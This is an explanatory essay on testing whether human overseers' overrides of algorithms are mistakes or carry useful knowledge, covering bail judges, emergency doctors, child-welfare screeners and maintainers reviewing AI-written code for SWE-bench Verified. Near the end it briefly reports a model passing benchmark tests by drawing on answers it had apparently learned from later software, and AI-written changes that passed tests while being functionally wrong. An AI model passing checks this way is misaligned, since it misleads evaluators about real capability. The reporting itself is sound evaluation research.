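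The test starts from the two ways in which a judge can go wrong. She can release someone who misses court, at a cost of r, or detain someone who would have appeared, at a cost of d. Only the ratio matters, so the two costs can add up to 1. If p is the chance that a defendant would miss court, given everything the judge knows, she minimises her expected cost by releasing the defendant when

p × r ≤ (1 − p) × d

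which simplifies to p ≤ d. A judge who considers a missed court date three times as bad as a needless detention has an r of 0.75 and a d of 0.25. She should release anyone whose risk is below 25% and detain anyone whose risk is above it. Economists call this maximising expected utility.

Rambachan then divides the recorded characteristics of defendants into two sets. Those in x₀ may affect how bad the judge considers each kind of mistake. For example, if x₀ includes age, she may consider it worse to jail a 19-year-old needlessly than a 40-year-old, and so accept more risk from the younger defendant. Those in x₁, such as a history of missing court, may affect only her estimate of the risk. This is called an exclusion restriction because it excludes x₁ from the judge's preferences.

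Among defendants with the same x₀, the judge should have a single threshold. Everyone she releases should be at or below it and everyone she detains at or above it. The same must then be true of averages, which gives the inequality that Rambachan tests:

highest μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ lowest μ̄₀(x₀, x₁)

Here μ₁ is the share of released defendants who missed court, and μ̄₀ is an upper bound on the share of detained defendants who would have missed it if released. The left side is the highest μ₁ in any group, and the right side is the lowest μ̄₀ in any group. For example, suppose 40% of the released defendants with a history of missing court missed it again, while at most 25% of the detained defendants with no such history would have. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. She could have reduced both kinds of error by detaining more defendants with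 that history and releasing more without it.

A judge's private information cannot justify this pattern. It may explain why she released one defendant with a bad history and detained another. But if she used it well, everyone she released would have a risk at or below her threshold, so their average risk could not exceed it.

The right side of the inequality depends on outcomes that nobody observed, so Rambachan uses the near-random assignment of judges to limit what they could have been. Take 100 defendants with similar files. A lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The ten she detained might all have appeared or might all have missed court, so the true number for the whole group is between 18 and 28. Another 100 defendants of the same kind, assigned by chance to a stricter judge, should have about the same number. This judge releases 60, and 9 miss court. Between 9 and 19 of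 the 40 he detained would therefore have missed court, which is 22.5% to 47.5%. In general, if L stands for the lenient judge and S for the strict one, the ceiling is

μ̄₀ = (share L detained + share L released who missed court − share S released who missed court) / share S detained

or (0.10 + 0.18 − 0.09) / 0.40 = 0.475 in the example. Without the lenient judge for comparison, the ceiling would be 100%, and the strict judge could never fail the test.

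The method requires defendants to be randomly assigned to judges, but the two judges can differ in their preferences and in how perceptive they are. In New York, judges rotate through shifts. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges in the same court and period saw different kinds of defendants, and found no significant sign of this except among young Black defendants.

In practice, few defendants have exactly the same file. Even with every characteristic reduced to two values, there were 134,062 combinations, averaging 4.24 cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on other judges' cases to predict missed court dates, and used it to sort defendants within each x₀ group into ten bands of predicted risk. He then checked whether the people a judge released from the five riskier bands missed court more often than the people she detained from the five safer bands could have if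 released.

### What a failed test means

The data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. After exclusions, the main sample had 569,256 cases and 265 judges. Rambachan tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each, and repeated the test with four versions of x₀. With so many tests, some judges would fail by chance, so he also reports a rate that corrects for this.

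| Characteristics that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed, before correction | Judges who failed, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age (25 or under, or older) | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the lowest corrected figure, which is five of the 25 busiest judges. Defendants before those 25 judges had less extensive criminal records than average, so the estimate may not hold for all 265 judges. It is a minimum because a judge can predict badly without producing a contradiction that the test can detect. Rambachan found similar results when he counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, and when he used another method to bound the missing outcomes.

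In theory, giving judges more freedom in their preferences can only make their decisions easier to justify. The higher failure rate in the last row probably arose because Rambachan built the risk bands separately for different versions of x₀, so the tests did not compare exactly the same groups of defendants.

The table might suggest that the assumption about preferences hardly matters, but it can decide the result. Consider an imaginary judge with this record:

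| Defendants | Share of those released who missed court | Largest share of those detained who could have missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 35% | 50% |
| Older | 15% | 25% |

If the test doesn't allow age to affect her preferences, she fails, because she released young people who missed court 35% of the time and detained older people who would have missed it at most 25% of the time. If the test does allow it, defendants are compared only with others in the same age group. She then passes, because 35% is less than 50% for young defendants and 15% is less than 25% for older ones. Her decisions are the same in both cases, and the result depends on whether the researcher accepts leniency towards the young as a possible aim.

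Rambachan proves that if x₀ includes everything on file, some set of preferences will justify any pattern of decisions, as long as the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as similar defendants whom the judge released. The exclusion restriction therefore serves as what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which cannot be learned from a record of choices. Rambachan suggests basing it on earlier research or on legal or social rules about which characteristics ought not to count, or trying several versions and reporting how the result changes. An organisation that reviews overrides would similarly have to say which facts about a case a reviewer may treat as important in their own right before it calls the reviewer mistaken.

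A failed test therefore rejects the joint claim that the judge made the best use of accurate beliefs about risk and that nothing outside x₀ affected her preferences. Either part may be false. Suppose she is more lenient towards parents of small children, but the files do not mention children. She could predict perfectly and still fail, because the test allows her preferences to vary only with what the files record.

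Assuming x₀ was right, Rambachan also found that the judges who failed the test underestimated the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Suppose one defendant has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who puts their chances at about 67% and 33% sees only a fourfold difference. She would release too many of the riskiest defendants and detain too many of the safest, even though she ranks the two correctly.

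### How accurate judges' overrides are

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could see an algorithm's advice when they departed from it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where they receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The law there allows them to consider only facts that bear on whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and it explicitly prohibits holding a refusal to admit guilt against a defendant. The metric measures the aim that the law assigns, so it has more authority than most.

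Judges can still legitimately disagree about how many people to release, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would miss court or commit a new crime if the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers a higher release rate should do as well as the algorithm does at that rate. If she does worse, she is releasing riskier people than the algorithm would.

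Missing outcomes are a problem here too, since the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues measured how the misconduct rate among defendants below a given score changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended that trend to estimate the rate if all those defendants were released. The estimate depends on how they extended the trend, but several methods gave similar results, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and bounded the rest.

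On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

The 90% is much higher than Rambachan's 20% partly because the two figures measure different things about judges in different cities. Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions no permitted preference can justify. Angelova and colleagues take the legal aim as given and ask whether the judge or the algorithm serves it better.

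They also checked whether other aims could account for the poor results. The pattern was similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was also similar within groups of the same race, age, education or severity of charge. Comparing within age groups matters because a judge who deliberately favoured young defendants would look inaccurate when young and old were compared together, but not when young defendants were compared with one another.

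The strongest sign of error came from a natural experiment. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose files suggested a low risk, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Someone else's crime does not make these defendants more dangerous, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would require jailing them because of it. A judge might fear being blamed for the next such crime, but that fear is a reason to doubt the decision rather than to widen the metric.

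The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and money. Angelova and colleagues take this and other evidence to suggest that the better judges have useful private information, which needs separate tests.

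Accurate and inaccurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar files, so counting overrides would not have identified the accurate ones. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, although the accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### Leniency towards young defendants

The example of a judge who favours the young has a real counterpart in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used reforms in Virginia and Kentucky as case studies of how much the effects of such tools depend on the judges who use them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges did use the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with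 lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of this disappointing result to judges being systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. By a metric that counts only reoffending, these overrides are bad. The pattern is consistent with a systematic mistake, but also with judges pursuing an aim that the metric doesn't measure.

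Judges may underestimate the risk of young defendants, because age is one of the best predictors of crime and people may not appreciate how good it is. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* describes Stevenson and Slobogin's analysis of the violent reoffending score from a different risk tool, COMPAS. On average, 18-year-old defendants scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Seven other tools gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history. Violent crime peaks at around 21, so the tools have some basis for this. A judge who sees an 18-year-old with a short record and thinks "low risk" may be wrong. The New York judges who reacted too little to differences in risk made the same general kind of error.

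The judges may have had an aim that went unmeasured. A sentence is also a punishment, and young people are less to blame for what they do, so being 18 raises a defendant's risk but lowers the punishment he deserves. Stevenson and Doleac note that leniency toward young defendants is in line with long-standing practice, and in the published version of their paper (2024) they describe the judges' systematic departures from the tool's recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, so a judge who thought they deserved less punishment had a reason to resist it.

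The second explanation is more convincing for Virginia. The judges had a score in front of them, so they did not have to work out the risk unaided, and they departed from it in a direction that a familiar sentencing principle predicts. Some of them may still have disbelieved the score, and the sentences alone cannot show how many. Asking judges to write down the chance of reoffending before they choose a sentence would help. If their estimates for young defendants were accurate and their sentences were still lenient, they would be pursuing a sentencing aim. If the estimates were too low, at least part of the leniency would be a mistake.

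Re-scoring the tool's recommendations on other crimes would not settle the matter. Young people are also at high risk of violent crime, so the leniency would look just as bad or worse on that measure, and no outcome in a court file shows how much punishment someone deserved. Rambachan's approach can at least allow for a preference for leniency towards younger defendants, which he cites as one that judges may have. When he let both race and age affect the New York judges' preferences, instead of race alone, the number who failed the test after correction fell only from six to five. Leniency towards the young therefore does not account for most of the failures in New York, though it may still explain the sentences in Virginia.

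Bail and sentencing also have different purposes, so the same preference can be an error in one and a legitimate aim in the other. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law does not allow a bail judge to release a high-risk 18-year-old because he is less to blame. A judge who gave him a shorter sentence for the same reason would be following established practice.

A consistent preference may also be one that no metric should include. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges using Virginia's tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Statistically, these departures from the score can look just like leniency towards the young. Rambachan's test would not count them as mistakes if x₀ included race, because it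 checks only whether some preference could explain the decisions. Someone has to decide whether the preference is legally and morally acceptable before adding it to a metric.

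## Testing whether overseers know something the AI does not

The judges who did better than the algorithm when they overrode it may have had useful private information. Less accurate overseers can have such information too, so comparing accuracy will not identify everyone who has it. In their audit for human expertise, Alur and colleagues instead test whether an expert can distinguish cases that the algorithm cannot.

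### Swapping predictions between matched cases

Suppose two patients have identical values for all nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Any algorithm that uses only those facts must treat the two patients alike. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need urgent treatment. She may have noticed something the score leaves out, or she may have been lucky, and it takes many such pairs to tell which.

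The null hypothesis is that the expert adds nothing to the recorded facts. As before, X stands for those facts, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from hearing Ŷ. If that is true, two patients with the same X could exchange predictions and the expert's record would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The test works like this:

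1. Pair the cases whose recorded facts are closest, until there are L pairs.
2. Measure the expert's error on the real data, such as the share of wrong decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Leave the outcomes where they are, and measure the error again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the real data each time. Call the number of repeats K.
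5. Work out τ, the share of the K shuffled records that have a smaller error than the real one. Settle ties with another coin toss.

τ is the p-value, roughly the probability that an expert with nothing to add would have done this well by luck. A value of 0.05 or less is the usual ground for rejecting the null hypothesis.

Take an invented doctor with 20 pairs of patients. In 12 pairs a swap changes nothing, because she made the same decision for both patients or because both had the same outcome. In the other eight she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. She admitted the right patient in seven of these pairs and the wrong one in the eighth. The coin tosses make each of the eight pairs right or wrong with equal probability, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely results. One of them has no wrong pairs and beats her record. Eight have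 one wrong pair and tie with it, and on average half of those ties count:

τ = (1 + 8/2) / 256 ≈ 0.02

She passes the test. Her decisions in the other 12 pairs don't affect this result, since any errors there appear in every shuffled record. She would still have passed if she had needlessly admitted all 24 of those patients and been far less accurate than a simple rule.

Her caution does not count against her either. Every swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged, and a swap that matters either adds one needless admission and one missed bleed or removes one of each, so the result is the same however much worse she thinks it is to miss a bleed than to waste a bed. But the test would not work if she admitted everyone, because no pair would contain two different decisions to swap.

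### What emergency doctors knew

Alur and colleagues ran the test on the 3,617 bleeding patients, with K set to 1,000. They repeated it with different numbers of pairs.

| Pairs | Pairs with identical recorded facts | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
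| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 1,543 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Among the 1,000 pairs of identical patients, only 44 could affect the result, and the doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of them. Yet the same doctors were less accurate overall than the rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1. They admitted 99% of the patients who had an adverse outcome but sent home only 24% of those who did not. Needless admissions lowered their accuracy, but when they sent someone home, they usually picked the right patient.

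The test does not identify what the doctors noticed. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs can make bleeding worse, the score does not include them, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them.

A simulation by Alur and colleagues shows that an expert can be much less accurate than an algorithm and still have information it lacks. The simulated expert saw a variable that the algorithm did not, but registered only whether each variable was above or below zero. The expert's mean squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, yet the test detected the extra information in 94% of runs. When the researchers added the missing variable to the recorded data, so that the expert no longer had any private information, the test raised a false alarm in only 3% of runs.

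False alarms become a serious problem when the paired cases are not really alike. If one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood pressure, a doctor may admit that patient for a reason the algorithm could also have used. With a threshold of 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is at most

0.05 + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ + 1/(K + 1)

where ε measures how far the correct chance of a swap departs from one half in the worst pair. Identical pairs have an ε of zero. With 100 pairs, 1,000 repeats and an ε of only 0.001, the ceiling rises to about 15%. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues forced all 500 cases into pairs, however poor the match, and the test "found" private information every time although there was none. The 1,000 identical pairs in the bleeding study avoid this problem.

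Small samples cause the opposite error, in which the test misses knowledge the expert does have. In simulations with 200 cases and 25 pairs, an expert had to pick correctly in about 75% of pairs for the test to detect that knowledge four times out of five. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, 60% was enough. If a hospital tests one doctor on a few dozen overrides and detects no extra knowledge, that is only weak evidence that the doctor has none.

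A harder problem is that the doctor's decision can change the outcome. The metric counts an urgent procedure, which takes place in hospital, as an adverse outcome. If some admitted patients had procedures they would have managed without at home, admission itself would raise the chance of a recorded adverse outcome, and the doctors would seem to have foreseen it. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that the researchers could see which discharged patients came back, though only to the same hospital system. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The bias can also run the other way, when admission prevents the adverse outcome that would have justified it.

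### Finding the cases where judgement helps

A hospital that knows its doctors add something on average still has to decide which patients need a doctor's opinion. It could examine each set of identical patients separately, but 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 such sets, most with only a handful of people.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. They put cases together when no algorithm of a chosen kind can usefully tell them apart, even if the recorded facts differ. Let F be the set of algorithms that an organisation could realistically use. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in F,

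|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, the predictions of every available algorithm are almost unrelated to the outcome. If the expert's predictions are still related to the outcome, the expert is contributing something that those algorithms cannot.

The method divides all the cases into groups of this kind. Within each group it then fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement alone. Where the judgement has no linear relation to the outcome, the formula gives it a weight of zero. The researchers prove that, in every group,

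error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any f in F + 2α

where both errors are mean squared errors. Suppose a group contains 100 patients, 50 of whom have an adverse outcome, and α is zero. The best an algorithm can do is give everyone a risk of 0.5, for an error of 0.25. A doctor admits 40 of the 50 who have an adverse outcome and 10 of the 50 who do not. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so her judgement should reduce the error by at least 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. Giving the patients she admits a risk of 0.8 and the others 0.2 does exactly that, with an error of 0.16.

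The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, looking for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as eight leading algorithms from a public competition. But in the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, each radiologist's readings matched the true labels better than any algorithm's. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group who had no collapse, while the algorithms cleared none of them. That radiologist also missed 16% of the real cases, so a hospital would have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

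These three radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had. They read the image better, so the remedy could be a better algorithm instead of new inputs. The "true" labels were also the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share a habit of reading certain shadows as harmless, the three would be scored as correct for that reading whether or not it was.

Shared habits can be strong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a test in which 15 specialists guessed which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real trial. They agreed so closely that they were statistically equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Their majority vote picked the winner in 24 of 50 trials. They would probably have looked skilled if the answer key had been a vote of other specialists.

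In a second experiment by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The researchers checked these guesses against recorded outcomes. The best set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of the photographs. Even so, the participants' guesses helped to predict success within every subset of photographs that F could not divide further. F included every decision tree up to five questions deep, so the finding applies to that whole class of algorithms rather than to a single weak one.

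Alur and colleagues also applied the method to the bleeding patients, using decision trees up to three questions deep, which reduced the 669 sets to seven groups. On 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still contained information that the trees could not provide, most clearly in one middle group. But using those decisions in every group lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a change that was not statistically significant.

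The seven groups were more useful for deciding when to involve a doctor. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the choice to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy consulted doctors only about that middle group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with the doctors' 77.0%. But it caught only 97.4% of those who did, short of the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. The researchers compared the policies on the same 724 patients, so the policies that look best may do less well on new patients.

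### Overriding a faulty risk score

A technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers see what overseers do when an algorithm lacks facts that the overseers can look up. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a call for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another call. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

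For some time, database queries gave the tool zeros in place of some nonzero values, so some scores came out too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Where they were wrong, the workers often acted as though they had seen the correct one:

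| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |
| All calls that needed approval to screen out | 66% |
| Calls that needed approval only because of the fault | 57% |

The workers were better at noticing missing risk than exaggerated risk. When the displayed score was too high, they responded clearly only if it was near the top of the scale.

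The investigators' findings are better evidence than the workers' agreement with the corrected score, which shows only that they agreed with a repaired algorithm. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. The decision to open a case is still another official's judgement, and the county made it only for calls that workers chose to investigate. Some of the recalculated scores may also reflect facts that emerged after the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this made little difference.

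The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but could not test either. Their result may not carry over to workers who have always had a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites less encouraging work by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

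The missing information was in the county's own database, so the fault called for repairing the inputs rather than changing the metric. Not every override was a correction, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the predicted risk is only one consideration, alongside the county's resources, any recent investigation and what the caller said. A worker who declined to investigate a high-scoring family might have fully accepted the score.

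### What a pass or a failure supports

A doctor who passes the swap test has helped to predict an outcome that the metric already counts. That is a reason to record what she noticed and give it to the algorithm, or to keep her reviewing the cases where she adds most. It is not by itself a reason to change the metric, since the metric was used to show that she was right. But passing the test does not show that the metric is complete. She may notice that patients take blood thinners and also care where they sleep, and the test would pick up only her knowledge of the blood thinners.

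Giving the algorithm everything the overseer knows is not always better. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), the agency deliberately limited the algorithm to a family's history and left current concerns to the workers. The researchers think this division may have helped the workers and the algorithm perform better together, partly because it reminded workers that their own diligence mattered. Keeping a human reviewer has risks too. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction can never hurt someone who combines it perfectly with what they already know, but people may combine the two badly. For example, a doctor might count a low haemoglobin reading twice, once directly and once through a high AI score that already includes it.

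A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose the invented doctor had admitted the patient with nowhere safe to sleep in each of the eight pairs that mattered. If housing has no bearing on the three recorded events, we would expect her to pick the "right" patient in about four pairs. Her τ would then be about 0.5, the same as for a doctor who tossed a coin, even though her reason could be a good one.

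If the hospital had recorded which patients had nowhere safe to go, it could run the test again with that record in place of the three events. She would be right in all eight pairs, and τ would fall to about 0.002. This would distinguish her from someone tossing a coin, but not from a doctor who wrongly believes that sleeping rough makes another bleed likely, a systematic mistake of the kind economists look for in judges. Alur and colleagues accept that experts may have aims other than accuracy, and warn against treating the result of their test as a recommendation to automate.

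## Separating reviewer noise from scoring flaws in AI benchmarks

The swap test compares a reviewer's decisions with a recorded outcome, so it cannot show whether the record itself is wrong. Counting rejections cannot show this either, because reviewers sometimes reject good work. An organisation can measure how often this happens by mixing reference items, whose quality is already known, into the outputs under review. If reviewers reject a third of the good reference items, they probably also reject about a third of the AI system's good outputs, and those rejections are not evidence against the metric.

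Software projects keep a history of the changes they accept, which provides a ready supply of reference items. A project's maintainers, the programmers who look after it, review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring), draws its 500 problems from the histories of 12 open-source projects. An AI system reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a change to the code. The change then has to pass hidden tests, some of which fail until the problem is solved, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The metric is the share of problems on which every test passes, and the target is usable code.

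### Reviewing code that passed its tests

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason.

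The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although each had already passed the tests and satisfied a maintainer. They mostly disagreed about finishing touches. On average, they rated these changes 90% of the way to acceptable.

The researchers did not tell the maintainers which changes came from people, and other work suggests that this precaution matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers on how willing they were to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed automatic checks. For revisions that reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents gave a lower rating when an AI had written the revision, and only 21 gave a higher one. The study found no evidence that experience changed this. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who closed proposals for no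 stated reason except that the code looked AI-generated. In most of the closures it examined, the maintainer left no comment. Counting such rejections against a metric would partly measure opinions about AI.

Hiding the author only partly solves the problem. METR concedes that maintainers might recognise the style of AI-written code or remember a change that their own project had merged.

### Allowing for reviewer noise

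Let q be the share of an AI system's outputs that are good. Reviewers accept good outputs at a rate s and bad outputs at a rate f, so their overall acceptance rate, a, is

a = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and would accept 68% of good ones. If they never accept a bad change, half of the model's changes are good. If they accept one bad change in ten, the share of good changes falls to about 41%, because some of the accepted changes are bad.

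| Share of bad changes that reviewers accept (f) | Estimated share of good changes (q), with a = 0.34 and s = 0.68 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 11% |

METR divided each acceptance rate by 68%, which is the same formula with f set to 0. The researchers could estimate s from the human-written changes, but they could not estimate f because they had no comparable set of changes known to be bad. When reviewers accept a smaller share of the AI's work than of the good reference items, an f above zero lowers the estimate of how much of the AI's work is good, so in this respect METR's adjustment favors the AI models.

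On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. The adjustment reduced this gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so reviewer noise accounts for about 11 points, less than a third of the original gap.

The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The researchers counted changes that failed the tests as rejections without asking the maintainers, so f matters only for changes that passed. If the maintainers accepted a tenth of the bad changes in that group, the adjusted gap would grow from 24 points to about 28.

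The estimate of s is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. METR's error margins do not account for this. If we treat the 47 decisions as independent, a 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 54% to 80%. Even with f at 0, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% could then have produced between 43% and 63% good changes. To save time, METR left about as many other human-written changes unreviewed.

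Recognition could also bias s. If maintainers approved some of the human-written changes because they remembered them, 68% overstates how often they would approve good work they had never seen, and the adjustment makes the AI models look worse than they are.

### What the maintainers objected to

The adjustment shows that noise cannot explain the whole gap. The maintainers' reasons give some idea of what else does. They sorted their rejections into three main groups:

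- **Core functionality:** the change does not solve the problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the change damages something that used to work.
- **Code quality:** the change is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Code quality is a goal the tests don't measure, so a messy change can pass all of them. The other two complaints are about things the tests are supposed to measure, so if a maintainer is right about one of them, the tests are too weak. METR attributed a meaningful share of the rejections to failures in core functionality. Catching both those failures and messy code would take stronger tests as well as a measure of code quality.

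The mix of complaints also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus satisfied the maintainers only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it failed the tests less often, and more of its changes fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

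A maintainer could be mistaken in saying that a change does not work, and running the code is a good way to check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. Of 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones. This supports the maintainers' claim that weak tests let faulty code through, although SWE-ABS did not examine the same set of changes as the maintainers.

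Stronger tests can also introduce a new flaw. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected the tests it had added and found that those for 53 of the 500 problems demanded details of the original programmer's solution, so a correct solution written another way could have failed. It revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

METR still found a gap when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human-written changes met a similar standard, so there was less noise to correct, and the unadjusted gap was 23.8 points.

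The study offers much weaker evidence about progress over time. After the adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the trend was reversed.

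The size of the gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. The study covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. The maintainers had no automatic checks to run while reviewing. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore presents the results as evidence about how to read test scores, not as a claim about the limits of the models' abilities.

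### Tests that fail good work

A test can also reject work that a reviewer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for such cases among 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because o3, one of OpenAI's models, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

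In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem without creating a function of that name would still fail.

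In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. For example, one change to a mathematics library had fixed three separate bugs. The task description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A high pass rate is weak evidence that a benchmark problem is sound, because a model trained on the answers can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

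METR found this kind of fault much less often. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had wrongly failed a valid solution on only one problem (3.7%). METR used this result to support its assumption that maintainers would also reject changes that fail the tests.

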